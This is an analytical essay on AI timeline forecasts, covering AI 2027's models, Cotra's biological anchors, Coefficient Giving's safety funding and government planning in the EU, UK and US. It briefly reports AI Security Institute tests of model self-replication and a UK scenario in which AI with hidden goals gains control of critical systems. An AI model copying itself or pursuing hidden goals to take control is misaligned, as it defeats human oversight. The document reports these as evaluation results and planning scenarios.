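The story's date also came before the published models. Lifland began the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but changing the story to match would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that they didn't work out a date and then put it in the story.

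The models had mistakes too. In one worked example, AI should have made research about 1.9 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but an error in the code raised the figure to about 3.1. Fixing this moved the model's median by around nine months. A graph also had to be replaced because it did not show a real trajectory from the model. Lifland credits two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with finding real problems. After he revised both models in May 2025, his medians moved from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

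The deeper dispute is whether each doubling of AI's time horizon should come faster than the last. Lifland argues that AI will one day beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches, so at some point growth must become faster than exponential. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

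Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why the bend should come in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had written down how hard he thought various jumps would be before seeing what dates they implied, and gave some weight to past data. This sensible precaution only protects against choosing the answer in advance. His sense of how hard a hundred-year task is may still be wrong, and nobody has seen an AI attempt one.

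In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic makes a different complaint about the second model, arguing that people are bad at listing the gaps between passing a test and doing real work, because they find new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. The reply is that with earlier tests it was generally clearer that passing them would be nowhere near enough. Past experience supports the critic, since people once thought chess required general intelligence, but the coding tests are much closer to real coding work than chess was to general intelligence.

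Lifland accepts many of the detailed criticisms but still thinks such forecasting is worth doing. To allow for unknown mistakes, he had set his final median for the superhuman coder at 2030, about two years later than the models' combined output, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. So a reader who followed the link from *AI 2027* to the forecast would have found medians from 2028 to 2033, all later than the year in the story's title.

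The critics showed that these models are too uncertain to justify choosing 2027 over 2031 as the date for AGI. Because of that same uncertainty, the models' errors don't justify concluding that AGI is decades away.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have published their changes of mind in unusual detail. These are their medians for AGI, in the group's sense of expert-level AI.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
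|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The corrections account for some of the delay in the forecasts during 2025. In December the AI Futures Project also released a new forecasting model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

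In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This cut was a judgement about one model, which shows that these forecasts still depend a good deal on the forecaster's general impressions.

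In its latest update, in August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and tried to depend less on time horizons. The new method it prefers uses "uplift", or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected an automated coder when it reaches about 20, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in spring 2028.

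The uncertain input is the uplift of 2. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who liked AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4, but they may well overrate their own product. The same calculation gives spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. This range is much narrower than the one the time-horizon method produces, so the change is an improvement.

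A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It deserves less weight than agreement between three independent forecasts would, since the same few people guessed the inputs to each. The AI Futures Project concedes that these people may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before he chose his own uplift numbers.

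### How the authors graded themselves

A big advantage of a dated scenario over a vague prediction is that people can check it. The authors worked out how fast the measures the scenario had predicted, such as revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up research, had moved compared with the scenario, then combined the results into one figure. Their first assessment, which Observer (2026) dates to February 2026, put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them.

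Progress may well have sped up between the two gradings, but part of the apparent rise could come from a change in method. For the August figure, the AI Futures Project dropped some older predictions about tests and computing power, and left out the Chinese company's computing power for lack of data.

If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo gave this little weight and moved his own date just one month earlier because of it.

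Todd notes that AI 2027 predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, and he ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey its authors had chosen. It also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and its authors think they would have heard by now if that had happened. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario.

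These grades cover the easier part of the forecast. AI 2027 warns that its predictions through the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and that what follows is much less certain. Someone could have got 2025 and 2026 right by extending the same trends, without believing that superintelligence would follow within a year. That prediction, which made the scenario famous, can't be graded until 2027.

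### How readers lost the median

In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the top of the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Until then, a reader could easily have missed this distinction. The introduction described the scenario as their "best guess", and a box further down called the pace of events in 2027 "roughly our median guess". The second phrase referred to how fast AI would improve once it reached a certain level, but a hurried reader would take it as a statement about the date.

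Lifland told AXRP that the attention *AI 2027* received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that its title had led more people to focus on the year than he had anticipated. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball, but neither man's remark shows that he adopted the date.

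Journalists adopted the date in the title of *AI 2027*. A year after publication, Observer wrote that there was one year to go until "that prophesied AGI moment", although the same article reported that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, many people will judge the authors by the year in the title.

Retellings distorted the revisions even more. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. But further down, the article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, which the group defines as a much higher bar than AGI.

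The 2034 date most likely came from the model's forecast for superintelligence with Lifland's numbers, so it probably wasn't Kokotajlo's either. In January the group's website opened with Lifland's settings, and the AI Futures Project complained at the time that several newspapers had presented the results as Kokotajlo's view.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, while the headline implied seven. He had then reversed more than half of that delay in April 2026, so when the article appeared, his median was about five years earlier than the date in its headline.

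## How funders turned timelines into budgets

A funder of AI safety needs some view of when transformative AI will arrive, because that determines which projects can finish in time. In 2020, the best-known forecast from Open Philanthropy, the largest such funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, put transformative AI at around 2050. By the autumn of 2026, the head of its AI grantmaking thought that transformative AI might be only a few years away.

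### The 2020 forecast

The forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) treats computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI, so it estimates how much would be needed to train a transformative model and when someone could afford it.

Nobody could measure the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. But it isn't obvious how much computing went into "training" a brain, because the training could include just one childhood or the whole of evolution. She used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives each estimate's typical amount of computing, counted in arithmetic operations, and the weight she put on it.

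| Anchor | What training would take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network as powerful as the brain by the methods of 2020 | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁷ | 65% in total |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
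| Evolution | The computing done by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these estimates were far too low. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had needed about 10²³ operations.

The three neural network versions differ in how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This feedback comes almost at once for a model learning to write good sentences, but might take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra's ranges for the three versions ran up to about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years, and she considered the time needed for feedback her largest source of uncertainty.

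Next came the cost. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander put the price of computing in 2020 at about a dollar for 10¹⁷ operations. A model needing 10³³ operations would therefore have cost ten quadrillion dollars, around twenty times all the money in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close this gap:

- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years.
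- The price of computing would halve every two and a half years.
- The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.

If the first halving also takes two and a half years, the cost of the model halves every 15 months, and the budget is large enough to pay for it in about 2040. A model needing ten times as much computing would become affordable only about two and a half years later, so anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion could still produce dates within the same century.

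Cotra's full calculation put limits on each trend and included some much larger requirements, so its dates were later. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that most of it had held up well. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they actually became about three times as efficient. Correcting this number in the simple example above moves the date from 2040 to 2030. Alexander reports that John Crox, who put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, also got 2030.

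Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow test. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

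She had also asked readers not to share key graphs widely, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The graphs' main number, the median, became famous anyway. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues, reasonably, that such an estimate may be useful in private but that publishing a number with so many caveats is a mistake. Still, the forecast also gave a one in ten chance of transformative AI by 2031, so the median alone was little reason to relax.

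In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had lowered the capability threshold for the AI she was forecasting. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce AI able to do the rest of science.

### Did long timelines control the grants?

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had sought money from Open Philanthropy, accused the funder of letting bad forecasts control its grants. He argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that before ChatGPT it had effectively assumed a median timeline of more than 30 years and a chance of ruin below 10%. He recalled staff telling him in person that the views on which they would judge MIRI were represented by Cotra's report and by one from Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI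 at about 5%.

Yudkowsky asked people to prove him wrong by showing that someone with shorter timelines and greater fears had been able to direct substantial amounts of money. Evidence that staff had been free to disagree would not count. He also did not accept Cotra's wide range of dates as a defence. He thought that a respectable-looking 10% chance had done harm by making the danger seem less urgent just as people were starting to notice it.

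Several people replied that he had misunderstood how the grants worked. One said that many of the staff had median timelines under 30 years, and that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous arrivals, because staff thought they could make more difference there. This approach is at least coherent, since a budget should depend on how much difference the money can make as well as how likely each scenario is.

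The grants offer some support. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took it seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Training researchers early was a good idea whether timelines were short or long, because work that might have suited a forecast of 2050 was already producing results by 2026.

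Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the general argument. He thought that funders who regard a danger as distant and unlikely mostly pay for papers that make things worse. He also said that when Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays challenging its views on AI, all the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. The judges defended the results, saying they had wanted the best challenges to their views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than they were.

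That defence is fair, but the contest's announcement contains better evidence for Yudkowsky than the prizes do. The judges, some of whom worked at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AGI by 2043, then roughly twenty years away, at between about 10% and 45%. Their timelines were less extreme than the ones he described, but still much longer than those common today.

Others in the discussion compared Open Philanthropy with other forecasters of the time. In her report, Cotra had expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and costs to reach only $100 million by 2030. If everyone else underestimated AI even more, Open Philanthropy's mistake looks less like a failure peculiar to its culture.

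Yudkowsky had also accused Oxford's effective altruists, a community that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. Toby Ord answered with AGI forecasts from 2017, which staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had drawn at his request without seeing each other's. The eight forecasts had medians ranging from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those was 2034. They are good evidence against the charge as it applies to Oxford, but they don't show how Open Philanthropy made grants.

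The critics of long timelines have also made forecasts that may prove wrong. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, although Alexander notes that Yudkowsky was not entirely serious about the number. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that parents conceiving a child then might have "a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. Someone replied that Cotra will deserve some credit for resisting such forecasts if they prove much too short. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly said nobody knew the date, and had called Cotra's timelines too long only when pressed to say which way they were wrong.

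Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's model shows how little it constrained the answer. He said he replaced the inputs he disagreed with in the spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

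Yudkowsky is right that Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast was too long, but that doesn't mean it controlled the money. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that on AI risk "no single institutional view exists". Both sides relied largely on people's memories. A list of the proposals Open Philanthropy rejected for assuming AI would come too soon would be much better evidence, but nobody has produced one.

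### The budget in 2026

Coefficient Giving has sharply increased its spending on AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published after August 2026, the head of that work reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

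The grants have become larger as well as more numerous. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI and pandemics, date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

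Coefficient's staff also approve grants faster. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to set up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

One team at Coefficient Giving plans explicitly for short timelines. Claire Zabel's staff profile gives her title as Managing Director, Short Timelines Special Projects. Her team looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon and gets them started. The team can plan for early arrival without predicting it.

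Zabel's team is an exception. Coefficient Giving organises its other AI teams by subject, and they hedge across possible timelines. The head of AI grantmaking is uncertain about the forecasts and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expressed the same view in March in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which described a "diversified approach to AI giving", with money spread over work that seems useful in many different futures.

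Berger's own views had changed nonetheless. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and had doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. But after years of half expecting progress to slow and seeing it continue, he had come to see rapid progress as the default. He added in a footnote that expecting recent trends to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles.

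His colleague George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for catastrophic risks, wrote a letter to family and friends about why AI could transform the world in the coming years. Coefficient published it as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) because it wanted more people to have such conversations, so the belief is now part of its public message as well as its planning.

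### Why the budget grew

Coefficient gives two main reasons for the urgency behind the sixfold increase since 2024, and only one of them is shorter timelines. Many experts, including its own head of AI grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner. Coefficient also expects a wave of new philanthropic money, and wants to build organisations that can use it well when it comes.

The second reason would hold even if transformative AI were decades away. An organisation with ten staff can't sensibly spend $50 million the day it arrives, because it needs time to hire, find managers and make plans. Coefficient therefore argues that a grant now is worth more than the same grant in two years. The expected donors include dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked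 on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient staff from May 2026.

Coefficient's giving to all causes rose by a little over half in 2025, to more than $1 billion. If AI safety had kept the same share, its funding would have grown from $168 million to about $250 million. By this rough estimate, the larger total budget could explain nearly half of the actual increase in AI safety funding, and a change in priorities could explain the rest.

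Shorter timelines were only one possible cause of that change. Funding for technical AI safety grew from $46 million to $157 million, which accounts for about three fifths of the increase. Berger wrote that the technical team had started slowly, and that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments more practical. Researchers had useful work to do but lacked money and people, which is a good reason to give more in any year.

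Coefficient hasn't published a total for 2026, so nobody can repeat the calculation. But it is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, where the date of transformative AI matters far less. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million partway through 2026. Some of that increase may reflect fears that AI will help people make dangerous pathogens, so biosecurity is a less useful comparison than global health.

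Both reasons depend partly on the AI industry doing well. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking lists the extraordinary revenue growth of AI companies as evidence for shorter timelines, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce the new donors. A slump in the industry could therefore weaken both reasons, particularly since some of those donors' wealth depends on AI company shares.

### How much of it is a bet on short timelines

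Coefficient's largest grant would still be fairly useful if the forecast dates passed without transformative AI. Rigorous alignment research is slow, and a new institute for it would probably be more useful in 2035 than in 2028, if it survives that long. The grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, lasts three years and would produce useful data either way. The work of Zabel's team depends most on short timelines being right, but Coefficient doesn't say how much the team spends.

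The claim that most of the work is worth doing under long timelines could mean just over half of it. In that case, nearly $500 million of the 2026 budget could depend on timelines being short, which is more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. The true figure may be much lower, but outsiders can't tell.

"Worth doing" is also an easier standard to meet than "the best use of the money". If transformative AI arrives in 2045, a safety project funded now could still do some good, but the same money could have done far more if Coefficient had saved it until researchers understood the systems better. Such a grant would pass the funder's own test and still lose value because the date was wrong. The larger budget is therefore partly a bet on timing, even when it pays for lasting work.

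Short timelines have also changed the kind of grants Coefficient makes. According to the recruitment post, staff now spend more of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. This takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed one call for proposals to free up time.

Funding new organisations is an odd choice for someone confident that AI will transform the world in 2027, because a founder hired this autumn would barely have started work by then. Berger wrote that some teams would seed organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, and warned that AI giving might therefore not rise dramatically in 2026. His warning about the total proved too cautious, but his plan needs at least two years to produce results. Coefficient's behaviour is more consistent with a belief that the next few years are unusually important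 than with a bet on any particular year.

The faster approvals are harder to judge. If timelines are short, starting good projects a year earlier is worth a few bad grants. If they aren't, Coefficient may have committed hundreds of millions of dollars with too little scrutiny. A new grantmaker there is likely to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, so one person's mistakes could be expensive. But delay has drawbacks under any timeline, and Coefficient says it has cut steps mainly where a grant was clearly good enough.

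### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another source of money for AI safety, works differently. In the comments on Coefficient's recruitment post, an occasional grantmaker for the fund explained that it temporarily hires people who know the field. They investigate for a month or two, then give millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. This procedure doesn't require them to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Any timeline behind the grants has to be inferred from who receives them, which is weak evidence because a fund expecting AI in 2028 and one expecting it in 2040 could both support the same well-run research group.

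The commenter wondered why Coefficient was so short of grantmakers if this simpler method worked. Coefficient replied that almost all of the fund's grants go to groups that apply, whereas Coefficient's new staff would spend much of their time working out what was missing and finding someone to build it. Coefficient also sometimes holds back on funding groups it likes, because the groups want to diversify their funders or because it has no time to investigate them again. So when Coefficient is cautious about a group, it doesn't necessarily think the group's work will come too late.

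Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which could give billions of dollars. If those funders follow its advice, Coefficient's judgement about which work is urgent will shape their spending, even if they never publish a timeline or settle on one.

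## What governments and safety institutes assume

A government's view of AI timelines is harder to find than a funder's, which eventually shows in its grants. People who argue that governments now expect transformative AI soon usually quote a leader's speech or a report from a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Both are weak evidence, as are planning scenarios. A leader can name a date without committing anyone to anything, and an institute can call AGI plausible without saying when it would arrive. Budgets and laws are better evidence because a government loses something if they turn out to be wrong, though most serve several purposes at once.

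### The European Commission

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made one of the boldest official forecasts at a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025. When the current budget was being negotiated, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

In the full *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of the current one from the start, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was flexible. AI was her first example of why this was risky, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. Straight after the forecast, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which suggests she was not confident of a date.

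Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris. There she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, whereas in May she said "we" expect it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what the claim was based on, and got an answer after about three months. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang (who runs the chip company Nvidia) and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

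On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. The letter had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within a week. The signatories wrote that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims they called "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked her to check companies' claims carefully and to seek impartial evidence. In Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025), the ICCL adds that relying on executives in this way could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

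The scientists did not mention Bengio when they listed the people she had relied on. He is a university professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and profit doesn't obviously explain his views. Her reliance on him weakens the charge that the Commission had simply repeated marketing. Still, the other three all run companies that gain from high expectations, and the date closely matches the one Anthropic had published two months earlier.

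It is also unclear when the Commission found these sources. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL noticed at least one link in the disclosure came from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied that its staff use AI every day, always with human oversight. The link proves little about how anyone wrote the speech, but it could have appeared because an official looked for support after the ICCL asked its question.

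The Commission replied to the scientists that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. A spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios instead of guessing the future. That principle is sensible and fits the argument about budgets, but the words "we expect" are a forecast, which the Commission in effect dropped without retracting.

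The year she named is almost over, and whether she was right depends on what "approach human reasoning" meant. If she meant reasoning that examiners can mark, AI's recent results in mathematics make the remark seem much more plausible than it did when the scientists objected. But she was wrong if she meant AI that can do a person's job unsupervised.

The critics were more worried about policy than about the speech. Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, signed the letter. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out that the Commission's AI Continent plan also expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Their examples of the cost are an AI tool for the Commission's own staff, at about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between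 2020 and 2024. They also object to the EU's aim to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years.

Little of this depends on AGI arriving in 2026. The timeline doesn't affect whether the staff tool is useful, and the Commission paid for those cloud services before von der Leyen gave her speech. The case for the data centres depends more on AI progress, because the EU would need fewer of them if AI stalled. Getting them wrong would also be expensive, since data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But ordinary demand for computing might fill them even if AGI were twenty years away.

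The budget she was arguing for depends even less on the date. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she presented a €2 trillion proposal for 2028 to 2034 and described it as more flexible. A government that keeps money unallocated leaves the people who hoped to receive it less certain, but it can respond if AI arrives early and spend the money on something else if it doesn't.

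The Commission's staffing hardly suggests that it expected a revolution within a year. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That unit is less than half the size of one MATS training cohort. In July 2026 the Commission responded to growing AI risks with another team of 38 people, according to McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

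### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing advanced AI since November 2023. In December 2025 it published its first public assessment of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 systems. The report calls it "plausible" that the trend it describes may lead in the coming years to AI that people widely acknowledge as AGI. AISI gave no date or probability, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

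AISI's evidence concerns particular skills. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of hacking and computer security tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. Their success rate on tests of self-replication (copying themselves onto other computers) rose from 5% to 60% in two years, although AISI saw no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. Some abilities lagged, such as designing plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models could find the DNA sequences a plasmid needs but struggled to design one from start to finish.

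These results show that AI was improving very quickly. To use them to predict when AGI will arrive, someone has to judge how far success in tests carries over to the rest of human work, which AISI didn't quantify. AISI doesn't need a date for most of its work, because testers who examine each new model will find a dangerous ability whether it appears in 2027 or 2037. A date would matter more if AISI were deciding how many testers to train, or whether to design tests now for abilities that no model has yet.

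Departments that have to plan for schools or pensions need more guidance than the word "plausible" gives them. The Government Office for Science has therefore written a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with AISI and the science ministry.

The office first built such a set in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. They picked five factors that were very important and very uncertain: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would get along. For each factor they described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

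For the June 2026 edition, the office kept this framework but made job losses a sixth factor, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. It scored each factor from 1 to 5, rewrote all the evidence and stories, and added a more hopeful scenario for balance. The five scenarios follow three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Trajectory | What the best AI can do by 2030 | What happens around it |
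|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Writes nearly all code and works as a competent assistant, but struggles with open-ended tasks | Little economic gain, few job losses, a market correction in 2028 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | The same | Many countries catch up, Chinese AI spreads, criminals misuse AI widely |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Most tasks a remote worker could do | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
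| Transformation Economy | Continues | The same, from 2029 | Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and profits flow abroad |
| Take-Off | Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | The US and China race, and AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems |

The office declined to say how likely any of these scenarios is. It argues that calculating probabilities does not settle anything under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This is reasonable for a workshop exercise, but a treasury dividing a budget among the five scenarios has to weight them somehow. Equal weights would imply a 60% chance of AI that can do most remote work by around 2030, a figure nobody estimated. The experts had voted for variety, so the number of scenarios on each trajectory is not a measure of its probability.

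The office asks each department to work out what a scenario would mean for its own area. Staff can then test how existing policies would perform, prepare for shocks and decide which early signs to watch for. The scenarios leave out British government action so that departments can add their own actions and see what changes.

Suppose a department wants to train thousands of junior programmers. AI writes nearly all code even in Slow Burn, so the plan looks bad in every scenario, and the department can drop it without predicting when AGI will arrive. A scheme to retrain office workers for other office jobs might do tolerably well in Slow Burn but fail in Transformation Economy. The department could still go ahead, but it should decide in advance how large a rise in unemployment would make it stop.

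The five scenarios cover a narrower range of futures than they appear to. In the two slow ones, progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's, so none of the five covers a stall that begins in 2026 or 2027. At the fast end, the best AI overtakes experts only from 2029. Amodei's latest forecast for powerful AI is earlier than that, so a department that had planned for all five scenarios could still be unprepared if he were right.

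The office wants the scenarios to become a "shared baseline" for the whole government. That would stop ministries from basing their plans on incompatible futures, but it would also give them all the same blind spots. I think the tradeoff is worth it, because most ministries would otherwise probably rely on a single unstated guess. The baseline would be safer if the office added scenarios for an early take-off and an early stall to the next edition.

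The scenarios also include risks from slow progress. The office warns that after a slowdown, institutions could be more easily "surprised" by a sudden breakthrough, and that China would be more likely to overtake the United States. A government that relaxed in 2030 because the forecasts had failed might be unready for a breakthrough in 2035.

The document opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy. The office says departments have widely used the 2023 set to test their policies. An example of a policy that changed as a result would be stronger evidence that short timelines affect British decisions.

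### The United States

American officials have disagreed more openly. Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI, told the columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected something close to AGI within a few years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. That August, Trump's own advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Under Sacks, the White House took a hands-off approach and played down safety concerns, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

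The administration became more cautious in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reviews companies' models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share theirs in 2024, under Biden, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. He had postponed an earlier version, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the new one cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The new version also ruled out interpreting the order as mandatory licensing.

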